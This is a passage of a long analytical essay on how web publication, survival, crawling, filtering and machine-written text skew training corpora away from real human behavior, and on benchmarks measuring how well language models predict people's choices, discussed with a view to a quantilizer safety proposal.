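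To see whether this scarcity matters, the researchers sorted documents into a group that showed the habits and a group that hardly did. The larger Qwen model rewrote each document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and the researchers trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the Llama model trained on the first group matched Qwen, and the other improved little. Only the first group's rewriting instructions asked for the habits. The experiment is good evidence that text rich in these habits helps, but it doesn't show that the original web pages would have been enough.

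The largest training sets of 2024 had at least 10 trillion tokens, more than a million times as many as this text had.

### Guessing the thoughts behind a page

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to restore the missing thinking. They treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer train of thought. They divided mathematical pages into short passages and asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to write the background knowledge and reasoning behind each one. They then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the passages and the inferred thoughts.

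The table gives the percentage of problems this model solved after different kinds of training, each with a budget of 8 billion tokens. MATH consists of competition problems and GSM8K of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
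| Inferred thoughts, mixed in with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Inferred thoughts, each paired with its own passage | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The paraphrases are the most informative comparison because GPT-4o-mini also wrote these and added reasoning to them. They account for 13.6 of the 19.6 points gained on MATH, or about 70%, so most of the improvement came from giving a small model more reasoning written by a stronger one, whatever its form. The rest came from pairing each thought with the passage it was meant to explain, which mattered more on GSM8K.

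A second experiment relied less on the stronger model. The small model first trained on a limited set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then wrote its own thoughts for new text and trained on those. Its scores on MATH rose for three rounds.

The inferred thoughts are much tidier than real ones. Ruan and colleagues' example, for a page on a statistical method, reads like a textbook explanation, with no wrong turns or doubts. So this experiment shows the value of reasoning that writers skip, whereas Ye and colleagues and both Gandhi papers show the value of the errors and checks that writers delete.

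### Useful traces and human ones

These four experiments used small models and mostly mathematical tasks, but in all of them, models were less capable when the deliberation was missing. They don't show that the restored traces resemble human thinking, because the traces came from search programs, a problem generator and other language models, and nobody compared them with what people thought.

Test performance is a poor guide to that resemblance. Ye and colleagues tried error rates from 1% to 50%, and more errors generally gave better results. None of those rates came from watching people solve problems. A developer seeking the highest score would choose a rate near 50%, however often people make errors.

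Ruan and colleagues' second experiment has a similar limitation. For each passage X, the model writes four possible thoughts and picks one at random, giving each thought Z the weight

w = p(Z, X)/q(Z | X).

p(Z, X) is the probability the model assigns to the thought and the passage together, and q(Z | X) is the probability of writing that thought after reading the passage. The formula gives a higher score to simple thoughts that make the passage likely, and a lower score to thoughts that were too obvious. That helps a model learn from text, but the real thought may be neither simple nor a good predictor of what the person wrote. If the shopkeeper chose the market square because her sister lives nearby, but wrote that it has more passersby, the inferred thought will almost certainly be about passersby.

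### Reasoning shaped by reward

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The reasoning often includes wrong turns and corrections, so it can resemble the deliberation that web pages lack, though how often each kind of step appears reflects what earned reward on the training problems.

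Suppose a model backtracks in 10% of its attempts at a problem, and those attempts succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. If each round of training taught the model to imitate only its successful attempts, backtracking would rise to 31% of attempts after one round, 64% after two and 88% after three. Only the initial 10% could have come from human text, and it matters less with each round.

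Real training is more complicated, but Gandhi and colleagues observed selection of this kind in 2025. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. One of the weakened habits persisted when the researchers taught Llama only that habit and backtracking. Qwen at first wrote out its checks in words, but later in training it tried one combination after another without comment. The researchers expect other tasks would favor other habits.

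The reward also discouraged giving up. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, so stopping without an answer was never the best choice. People often drop a puzzle that is taking too long.

One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post thought that questions about a model trained only to predict human text were academic by 2024, since developers were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. That fairly describes the assistants people use, but those assistants were already a poor fit for Jermyn's proposal.

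### People who think aloud

Psychologists can study how people deliberate by asking them to talk while they do it, which produces a transcript called a think-aloud protocol. *An fMRI dataset of verbalized spontaneous thought with annotated transcripts* describes one collection, in which 118 people said whatever came into their minds during ten-minute brain scans. One session each would give nearly 20 hours of speech. Like the voice recorders in the speech studies, these sessions ran for a set time, so dull and abandoned thoughts had a good chance of being transcribed.

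Those participants had no problem to solve, so their transcripts show how thoughts wander more than how people reach decisions. Even when people do have a problem to solve, some of their thoughts pass too quickly to say aloud, and others they would rather not share with a researcher. Thinking aloud may also change how they think. Still, a think-aloud transcript records false starts as they happen, while a model that infers thoughts from a finished page has to invent them.

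Gandhi and colleagues say that expert problem solvers use the four habits, but they counted the habits only in documents and model output. A proper comparison would give people and models the same puzzles and count how often each backtracked, checked a result or gave up.

In November 2021, MIRI set out to buy written deliberation on a large scale. Its Visible Thoughts Project asked writers for text adventures in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens. Before each passage of the story, the writer would record the dungeon master's thoughts, which could include facts about the fictional world, worries about the plot and guesses about what the player was wondering. Each step would have about 250 words of thoughts and about 50 words of story, so roughly four fifths of each adventure would be text that a published story leaves out.

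MIRI hoped to train a model to write such thoughts before its story text, so that people could read the thoughts and edit them to change the story. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on AI systems having thoughts humans can interpret, but wanted evidence about whether the approach could work. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and $1 million for a further 100. It guessed that 100 adventures would total 30 million words and take 20 years of authors' time.

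The dataset would have been selective too. MIRI wanted unusually introspective writers, paid only for work that met its standard, and gave applicants feedback before offering them a contract. Its instructions asked for thoughts that helped construct the story, not explanations added afterward, but made it optional to include passages where the dungeon master ran out of ideas and had to back up. Writers who knew that a reviewer would judge their thoughts also had a reason to tidy them.

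By January 2022, MIRI had one successful partial adventure as an example. It withdrew the $20,000 prizes in March 2023 and paid $10 a step for new work. MIRI stopped recruiting writers that October and shut the project down in May 2024. The notices give no reason, and there is no sign that MIRI released a finished dataset.

The plan was large enough to be useful. Thirty million words is about 37 million tokens, more than four times the 8.3 million that Gandhi and colleagues needed to change how Llama learned. At MIRI's estimated pace, people could have written those 8.3 million tokens in about four and a half years of combined work. Human deliberation on that scale is expensive but affordable for a large AI company, although text adventures might not help with mathematics or running a shop.

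### Mailing lists, version histories and discussion pages

Some deliberation does reach the public web, usually because a group has to make a decision in writing. On the mailing lists of open-source software projects, programmers propose changes, find faults in them and withdraw them. These lists contain rejected plans and the reasons for rejecting them, which finished documentation omits. But contributors know that colleagues and future employers may read what they write, and they can settle delicate matters in private. The lists also cover only work that people organize through public mailing lists.

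Version histories avoid some of these problems, because software can save every version of a document, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. A history of the shopkeeper's plan might contain the paragraph about the station and show that she deleted it, but probably not that the rent was too high. Authors also decide when to save and may tidy up first, so an idea that lasted ten seconds leaves no version. Programmers can combine a week of failed attempts into one clean change before anyone else sees it.

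Discussion pages, such as those behind Wikipedia articles, contain more of the reasons for decisions than the finished text does. People use these pages mostly when they disagree, so anyone relying on them is likely to overestimate how much argument goes into an ordinary decision.

The comments on Yudkowsky's post preserve some of the deliberation. One participant crosses out words in another's sentence and suggests replacements, and another concedes that he may have misunderstood. The post itself has no crossed-out words, though Yudkowsky first wrote it on Twitter and it was later edited. Even in the comments, readers see people correct one another far more often than abandon an idea on their own.

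Participants can also publish a private conversation afterward. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* announced a series of chat logs between Yudkowsky and other AI safety researchers, which it described as "relatively unedited and raw". The logs may well be more candid than a paper by the same people, but the participants had strong views on a subject they had studied for years, and they agreed to let strangers read them. Two shopkeepers deciding over the phone whether to open on Sunday have no reason to publish a transcript, and few people would read it if they did.

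## Which published text survives, is collected and is kept for training

Publication is the second of the five stages between an act and a training corpus. A copy of the text then has to survive, a collector has to pick it up, and developers have to keep it. Most text is lost at one of these stages, but this changes how often each behavior appears in the corpus only if some kinds of text are lost more often than others.

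### Estimating how many books are lost

Medieval libraries burned, insects ate pages, and people cut up parchment to stiffen book spines or wrap meat. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated how many chivalric and heroic tales in six European languages disappeared this way. Nobody has a list of the lost tales, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species their surveys have missed.

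Suppose a birdwatcher records 12 species in a wood, six of them once, three twice and the rest many times. Because she saw so many species only once, she has probably missed others. A method called Chao1 estimates how many she missed by squaring the number of species seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. That gives 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 missed species, or 18 in all.

Kestemont and colleagues treated each tale as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. They counted 799 tales in 3,648 manuscripts, with 326 tales surviving in one manuscript and 143 in two. From these counts, they estimated that 326²/(2 × 143), or about 372, other tales were lost, so 68% of the tales survive. They used an extension of the method to estimate that only 9% of the manuscripts survive. The method estimates the minimum loss, so both survival rates may be too high.

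Tales survived more often than individual manuscripts because scribes made copies of them. If each manuscript had a 9% chance of surviving, a tale with ten copies would have a 61% chance and a tale with fifty would have a 99% chance. Even random destruction therefore removes obscure tales more often than popular ones. But T counts copies, and random loss does not change any tale's expected share of the surviving copies, so its main effect is to make the record less varied.

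Some kinds of manuscript probably survived at higher rates than others. Kestemont and colleagues cite earlier estimates for the Holy Roman Empire that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts survived, compared with 20% of expensive ones. They warn that these figures come from a few catalogs of well-protected collections, whose compilers often left out cheaper books. Their own survival estimates also vary by language, from 5% for English manuscripts to 19% for Irish ones. With an overall survival rate of 9%, if every copy of one kind of text survived, its share of the surviving manuscripts would be about 11 times its original share.

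### Vanished web pages and deleted tweets

Web pages disappear much faster than parchment. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled almost a million pages that Common Crawl had archived between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of all the sampled pages and 38% of those from 2013 were no longer online. In most cases the website still worked but the page had gone.

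This loss matters less for training than it seems, because every page in the sample was already in an archive that developers use. Pages that vanish before anyone collects them matter more, and a sample drawn from an archive cannot include them. Sampling from an archive also affects estimates of how many dead pages other archives hold. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that its Wayback Machine has copies of about half the dead pages in the sample, but the Wayback Machine has taken in recent Common Crawl data, so it was bound to hold many of the same pages.

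Chapekis and colleagues collected 4.8 million tweets as people posted them in spring 2023, so they could count the ones that later disappeared. By mid-June, 18% were no longer public. About 3% of the tweets disappeared within a day and 15% within a month, so someone who collected tweets a month after posting would have missed most of the ones that disappeared.

These losses were uneven. Nearly half the tweets in Turkish and more than half the tweets from accounts with the default profile picture disappeared, compared with only 12% of replies. When an account vanished, all its tweets disappeared too, regardless of content. The researchers did not classify tweets by the behavior they described, so it is unknown whether people were more likely to delete tweets about failed plans than tweets about successful ones.

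Because 82% of tweets survive, no type of tweet can have a share of the surviving tweets more than 1.22 times its share of those posted. For web pages, with a 75% survival rate, the limit is 1.33. Losses this size can hide some kinds of text but can't greatly inflate the share of any. Collection and filtering remove far more text than disappearance does.

### How a crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl's program starts from a list of web addresses and follows links to find others. It cannot fetch every page, so it ranks domains by how closely other domains link to them and sets a higher page limit for those ranked higher. It may never find a page that nobody links to.

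In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ranked the domains in the August 2026 crawl by the number and importance of the links pointing to them. The top 1% supplied about 29% of the pages with enough text to analyze, partly because well-known sites have more pages.

The other 99% of domains supplied 70.5% of the pages. They include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor, so ordinary businesses are well represented as publishers. But these businesses use their websites mostly to advertise, and a restaurant is unlikely to have a page about an evening when it had no customers.

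The crawler also misses pages it can't access. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* says in its methodology that sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented in Common Crawl. Those barriers exclude much of what people write for friends or colleagues and much professional journalism.

Site owners can also turn crawlers away, usually with robots.txt, a file listing which programs may visit which pages. Common Crawl obeys these files, but not every crawler does. Many owners began to refuse AI companies' crawlers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, new restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in C4, a popular training set made from Common Crawl, and more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers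 by default for new customers. The Internet Archive now lists bot blocking, along with paywalls and logins, among the obstacles to preserving the web.

Some kinds of publisher have more reason than others to refuse crawlers, and this distorts how often different behavior appears in the corpus. A newspaper sells its articles, while a hair salon wants people to find its opening hours. If newspapers refuse and shops don't, the corpus will lack reports of shopkeepers who charged cards twice but still contain the shops' descriptions of themselves. Refusals mostly affect later crawls, so a developer may still have plenty of old news but little about how people behave now.

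### Upvotes and quality classifiers

An early method of choosing good pages relied on readers. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three "karma", roughly upvotes minus downvotes. After removing duplicates and some other pages, OpenAI had about eight million documents, which it called WebText. This method excluded any page whose only link had two karma, even if the page accurately described someone's day.

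Few pages ever appear on Reddit, so for GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a program to recognize similar text. The classifier worked in three steps:

1. OpenAI gathered examples of text it considered good, from WebText, Wikipedia and books, along with examples of unfiltered web pages.
2. The classifier learned which words were more typical of the good examples and used them to give any new page a score between 0 and 1.
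3. A random draw decided whether to keep the page, with a chance of (2 − score)⁻⁹.

Unlike most factors in the recording probability, the chance that a page passed OpenAI's filter has an exact formula. A page with a score of 1 was certain to pass, a page with 0.9 had a 42% chance, a page with 0.5 had 2.6% and a page with 0 had 0.2%. If accounts of gambles typically scored 0.9 and accounts of caution 0.5, an account of a gamble would be 16 times as likely to pass. OpenAI did not filter by behavior, so any effect of this kind would come from differences in wording. The classifier had learned from pages that Reddit users liked, so their votes also affected whether pages that no Reddit user had seen would pass.

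In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues built a similar classifier and tried it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. The classifier did not favor trustworthy news sources over untrustworthy ones.

A classifier that keeps a larger share of some writers' text than of others' can change how often a behavior appears in the training text, even if it treats every behavior alike. Suppose half of all shopkeepers' stories come from rich towns, where 10% of shopkeepers let customers pay later, and half from poor towns, where 30% do. The true rate is 20%. If a classifier keeps 40% of the stories from rich towns and 20% of those from poor towns, two thirds of the remaining stories come from rich towns and the rate falls to 16.7%.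 A quantilizer meant to act like a typical shopkeeper would then act more like one from a rich town.

### Discarding 96% of the documents

Current developers use simple rules as well as classifiers. The rules for Dolma, an open training corpus, are typical. According to *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026), they drop lines that don't end in punctuation, then reject texts with too much repetition, too few common English words or too many lines that begin with bullet points. These rules remove menus and spam, but they would also remove the diary of someone who writes "tues – quiet, 3 customers, shut early".

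*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and spam cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original. Many of the removed documents were copies, because successive crawls visit the same pages, so the share of distinct writing lost was smaller than 96%.

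Removing duplicates makes T a better guide to behavior when people have copied some stories more than others. If a hundred websites carry the same account of a gamble and the developers keep one copy, the gamble counts once. But if a hundred journalists each retell the story in their own words, the filter would probably keep all hundred versions.

An additional filter can keep almost any share of the text, depending on its threshold. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports on a German corpus in which a filter based on a language model scored text that had already passed simpler rules. In a sample from one crawl, a minimum score of 1 kept 48% of the words, a minimum of 2 kept 17%, and a minimum of 3 kept 4%. The lowest threshold could at most roughly double any kind of text's share of the corpus, while the highest could multiply it by up to about 26. The filter's actual effect on the mix of behavior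 in the corpus is unknown, because nobody compared the behavior described in the accepted and rejected text.

### Web pages rewritten as encyclopedia articles

Developers can have a language model rewrite awkward pages instead of discarding them. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had one of Meta's Llama models turn 164,000 web pages into Wikipedia articles. The articles averaged 708 tokens, down from 1,243 for the originals, and were generally less detailed. A limit of 1,024 tokens per article may have caused some of the shortening.

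The researchers then trained small models on a mixture of original pages and articles. With 32 articles per page, the models predicted unseen web text better than models trained on the original pages alone, and as well as the researchers would expect from training on 1.48 times as much original text. Changing the style of text can therefore help a model learn what people write, at least when the originals stay in the mixture.

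This measure of prediction covers all kinds of text at once, so it could improve while the model became worse at describing hesitation or failure. Kim and colleagues did not check which details the articles left out, but encyclopedia articles are rarely written in the first person. A forum post in which a shopkeeper sits in her van for an hour and then cancels an order might become a paragraph on how retailers manage stock.

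If developers rewrite only the pages that a classifier scores highly, those pages gain weight in the training text. With one original and 32 rewritten versions, all used equally, such a page would count 33 times as often as a page that wasn't rewritten. Rewriting every page the same number of times doesn't change the pages' relative weight.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Many people now publish text that a language model wrote for them. Researchers estimate how much of the web is machine-written by running pages through detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of machine writing. Visokay and colleagues did this for 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for human pages the detector wrongly flagged and machine-written pages it missed. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 490,000 English pages for the Pew study. *DeGenTWeb* (He and colleagues) looked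 for entire English-language sites with mostly machine-written prose. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined newly published English websites.

| Study | Text counted | Period | Share machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, including AI-edited ones | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, including heavily AI-edited ones | July 2026 | 10% |
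| He and colleagues | English sites with mostly machine-written prose | January to July 2026 | at least 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, including AI-assisted ones | Mid-2025 | about 35% |

Most of these figures measure different things. Machine writing is more common in new text than across the whole web, which still includes many pages from before ChatGPT. The first two rows are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of pages entirely in English contain machine-written text, more than three times the Pew figure, even though both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram.

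Machine-written pages that the detector missed explain only part of this gap. As Visokay and colleagues used it, the detector caught about 72% of fully machine-written English in tests on unfamiliar text. Applying that rate to the Pew figure would raise it only from 10% to 14%. But the Pew team seems to have set a stricter threshold, which would miss more. In crawls from before ChatGPT, the Pew team flagged about 1% of pages, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English pages. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. For now, the safest conclusion is that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain machine-written text.

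The share of machine-written text also depends on the kind of site. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 11.6% of pages on the most central domains and 27.5% of pages on the least central. They also found it on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. Forums may contain less of it. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.5% for Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024, compared with roughly 40% for contributions to Medium and Quora.

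A machine-written page about a shopkeeper's day may not describe any real person's day, in which case it adds to T without recording any behavior. But some of the pages in these counts describe real events, because detectors also flag text that a person wrote and a model then edited.

Machine-written text may also make the corpus more cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues scored websites for positive sentiment, and the average was 0.70 for AI-generated or AI-assisted sites and 0.34 for the others. The AI sites were also more similar to one another in meaning. The researchers found no significant evidence that factual errors became more common as machine-written text spread. Some of the cheerfulness may come from the sites' purpose, since He and colleagues found that mostly machine-written sites more often sell goods and services.

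Machine text could make up a larger or smaller share of a finished training set than of the crawl. Fluent, well-punctuated machine text should easily pass filtering rules like Dolma's, but a developer who runs a detector could remove much of it.

### Training on the outputs people choose

People often ask a language model for several versions of a text and publish the one they like best. When developers train the next model on the published versions, this choice becomes another stage of selection, and it repeats with every new model.

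*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes repeated training on outputs that people choose. In its setup, someone sees K outputs and chooses one. Each output x has a preference score r(x), and the chance of choosing it is proportional to e^(r(x)). The next model trains on the chosen outputs, and the process repeats.

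Suppose 10% of a model's accounts of people's decisions are exciting and the rest are dull. Readers compare two accounts at a time, and when one is exciting and the other dull, they choose the exciting one three times in four. (An exciting account's e^r is then three times a dull one's.) If p is the share of exciting accounts, their share among the chosen accounts is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.75. If each round starts with the share from the last, exciting accounts make up 14.5% after one round, 51% after five and 95% after ten.

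Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^r*,

where r* is the highest score the original model can reach. In the example, the first round must raise the average by at least 0.06, and it actually rises by 0.09, from 1.2 to 1.29. Growth stops only when all outputs have the same score, and the process ends with nothing but the highest-scoring outputs. When K is very large, each output's frequency is multiplied by e^r divided by the average of e^r. This is the formula for T again, with e^r in place of the recording probability.

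The proof assumes that everyone has the same, unchanging preferences. It also requires that the score has an upper limit, that the original model sometimes produces outputs at or very near that limit, and that each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies of the chosen outputs. Real publishers disagree about what they want, and many people publish the first version they get. The theorem therefore shows what a consistent preference would do if nothing opposed it.

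Adding human text in every round works against it. The table continues the example, with exciting accounts making up 10% of the human text, and shows where their share eventually settles.

| Machine-written share of training text | Exciting accounts, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

Human text keeps the drift small until most of the text is machine-written, but the drift never disappears. Ferbach and colleagues prove both points in general. The average of e^r stays above its level in the human text, and the distance from the human text has a fixed limit, provided that the machine-written share is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs a person chooses among. With four outputs, the share must be below 25%.

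The 24% estimated for Common Crawl is just under that line, but at K = 4 the guaranteed limit is still about 4.2 bits, more than five times the distance between T and H in the gamblers example. The actual shift could be far smaller. In the 25% row of the table, where readers choose between two accounts, the limit is 0.58 bits and the actual shift is about 0.002 bits.

The experiments in the paper used simple artificial data and small photographs. In one experiment, the preference score was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an airplane. In each round, the researchers generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 chosen by score, and retrained the model on those. Over ten rounds, airplanes crowded out the other nine kinds of image. In another experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the image showed. Some kinds of image still became more common and others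 rarer, apparently because the classifier recognized some kinds more easily. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change in response to the model's output, and includes an experiment with GPT-2 on news text. Human data still has a stabilizing effect, but preferences can drift along with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers people who choose outputs to mislead the next model. In its image experiments, a limited amount of real data was not enough to prevent this.

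Human text can only pull a model back toward what people have written and published. In the gambling example, a third of the human records describe gambles, so adding more human records would keep the model near that rate, even though only one person in twenty gambles.

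## How closely language models predict what ordinary people do

Psychologists, economists and pollsters have measured H for some situations, but nobody has measured it for most. They put the same question or game to many people and record every answer, even the dull and foolish ones. These records therefore give a fairly direct view of H, which researchers can compare with a language model's predictions.

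A mismatch may have causes other than the corpus. The model may have learned T badly, post-training may have changed its output, the prompt may not suit it, or it may be too capable to imitate someone who makes mistakes.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into one standard test of how well language models predict how groups of people answer questions. The datasets include opinion polls, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and factual quizzes, and the participants came from more than 130 countries. For each item, the model is given a multiple-choice question and a description of the people who answered it, and it predicts what share of them chose each option.

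The score rests on the total variation distance. To calculate it, add up the differences between the predicted and actual shares and halve the total. The result is the fraction of people whose answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. SimBench compares the model's distance with that of a blind guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance/blind guess's distance).

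A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than the blind guess scores 0.

In the earlier example, 60% of people act cautiously, 35% make an ordinary attempt and 5% gamble. The blind guess gives each act 33.3%, so its distance from H is (26.7 + 1.7 + 28.3)/2, or 28.3 percentage points. A model that reproduces T exactly predicts 20%, 46.7% and 33.3%, and its distance is (40 + 11.7 + 28.3)/2, or 40 points. Its score is 100 × (1 − 40/28.3) = −41. Someone with perfect knowledge of that corpus would do worse than someone with no knowledge at all. (When people split evenly, the blind guess is exactly right and the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the blind guess's average distance over the whole dataset.)

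*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart two answers are. If the cautious people in the example stake nothing, the ordinary ones $50 and the gamblers $100, turning H into T means moving 11.7% of people from $0 to $50 and 28.3% from $0 to $100. The distance is then 0.117 × 50 + 0.283 × 100, or about 34. If all of them moved only to $50, the total variation distance would still be 40 points, but the Wasserstein distance would fall to 20.

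BehaviorBench includes economic games and a personality test. Huang and colleagues check whether a model can predict what a particular person will do, and whether its predictions overall have the same distribution as people's answers. The second check covers the model's output over many runs, which is how a quantilizer would use it.

### SimBench scores before and after post-training

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. For several of them, they tested both the pretrained version and a post-trained one.

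| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |

The largest OLMo-2 scored 15.9, the highest of any pretrained model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model, had the highest score overall, at 40.8. On average, Claude's predictions were 19 percentage points away from people's answers, compared with 28 for that OLMo-2 model and 35 for the blind guess. Ten of the 45 models did worse than the blind guess.

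The two columns measure different things. For the pretrained models in the left column, Hu and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to each option letter as the next token, which is a distribution that someone could sample from. For the post-trained models in the right column, they asked the model to write down its estimate as percentages. When they used the option probabilities of post-trained models instead, the scores were much lower, in many cases far below zero.

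Jermyn proposes sampling from a pretrained model, so the left column is more relevant to his proposal. The scores there are poor, but the test doesn't suit pretrained models well. Its prompts tell the model that it is a group of individuals with certain characteristics, then present a question with lettered options. Few human documents look like that, and a pretrained model might do better continuing an ordinary story or interview.

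In most model families, larger versions scored higher, and this held among pretrained models too. A larger pretrained model usually predicts its corpus better, so in these tests models closer to T were generally closer to H as well. Much of the error at these sizes probably comes from models learning T imperfectly, and selective recording would matter more once that error had shrunk.

Post-training helped most on questions where people agreed, raising scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the pretrained versions did better. For questions with two options, the advantage switched at a split of about 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues explain that pretraining rewards a model for covering everything people write, while post-training rewards it for finding one good answer. A pretrained model may also spread its probability evenly when it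 makes little sense of a question, which could explain some of the pattern because an even spread is nearly right when people are evenly divided.

The leading models, all of them post-trained, did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes. They did worse on choices, such as which gamble to take, and a quantilizer depends on predictions of choices. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than the blind guess. Selective recording might contribute, since people constantly publish their opinions but seldom publish accounts of manipulating others. Hu and colleagues instead point to post-training that discourages models from expressing manipulative or conspiratorial views. Either cause would lead models to portray people as nicer than they are.

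### Stating the percentages and sampling the answers

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared post-trained models' estimates of how a group answers survey questions with the answers the same models gave on the group's behalf. They used questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. For 37% of the questions, the answer a model estimated to be most common in the group differed from the one it was most likely to give on the group's behalf.

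The stated percentages fit people's answers better than the models' own answers did, mainly because they were more spread out. On a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split, people's answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages averaged between 0.83 and 0.87, and the models' own answers between 0.17 and 0.51. The two methods were about equally good at picking the group's most popular answer.

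A model might therefore predict that 40% of shopkeepers would hold a sale, 35% would advertise and 25% would change nothing. When told to act as a shopkeeper, the same model might hold a sale 95 times in 100. A quantilizer that sampled its actions from the model's role-play would hardly ever leave things as they were.

High scores for stated percentages can also be misleading. One of the three models, OLMo-3.1, had seen virtually no Mongolian text, yet its percentages fit only one country better than Mongolia. Mongolians were almost evenly divided on many questions, and OLMo-3.1's percentages were also fairly even. Liu, Kaneko and Chu obtained this ranking without telling the model to answer for a particular country, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the model had learned about Mongolians.

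One proposed method mixes the stated percentages with the distribution of the model's own behavior, so that the result keeps the shape of the stated percentages but usually has the same top answer as the model's behavior. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, this raised agreement with the model's top answer from 72% to 96%. It also made the distribution a slightly worse description of people, increasing its distance from their answers from 29 to 34 percentage points.

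Someone who wants to imitate people could instead draw an action at random according to the stated percentages. This works when the list of options is short enough to give each one a percentage, but Jermyn's quantilizer samples whole plans, and nobody can list every plan a person might write.

BehaviorBench reports similar results for newer models. Answers predicted by the leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied less than people's answers, with a standard deviation 53% to 70% as large. The models' average answers were more accurate, differing from the human averages by between a quarter and a half of a human standard deviation.

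A narrow spread matters most for rare behavior. Suppose people's actions follow a normal distribution, and a model gets the average right but has 60% of the spread. About 2.3% of people exceed a level two standard deviations above the average. That level is 3.3 of the model's standard deviations above the average, so only 0.04% of its samples exceed it, about 50 times too few.

Greater general ability did not solve the problem. In one task, models had to reproduce how people play the first round of several games, with choices on a scale from 0 to 100. Random variation between samples of people accounts for a distance of about 2. GPT 5.4 had a distance of 31.4. Claude Opus 5 had 26.7, about the same as the 26.9 of Qwen3-4B, a very small model. DeepSeek V3.2 did best among the general-purpose models, with 16.9. Huang and colleagues report no results for a purely pretrained model, so these figures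 can't show whether the narrowness comes from the corpus or from post-training. The SimBench results suggest post-training.

### Are the predicted people too rational?

If people publish their successes and edit out their mistakes, a model trained on that text should overestimate how competent, consistent and successful people are.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict what a participant would do in nearly 10,000 choices between two gambles. At least 15 people had faced each choice. In the simplest theory of rational choice, people take the gamble with the higher expected value. A 60% chance of $10 is worth $6 on average, so by this rule everyone should prefer it to a certain $5, but plenty of people would take the $5.

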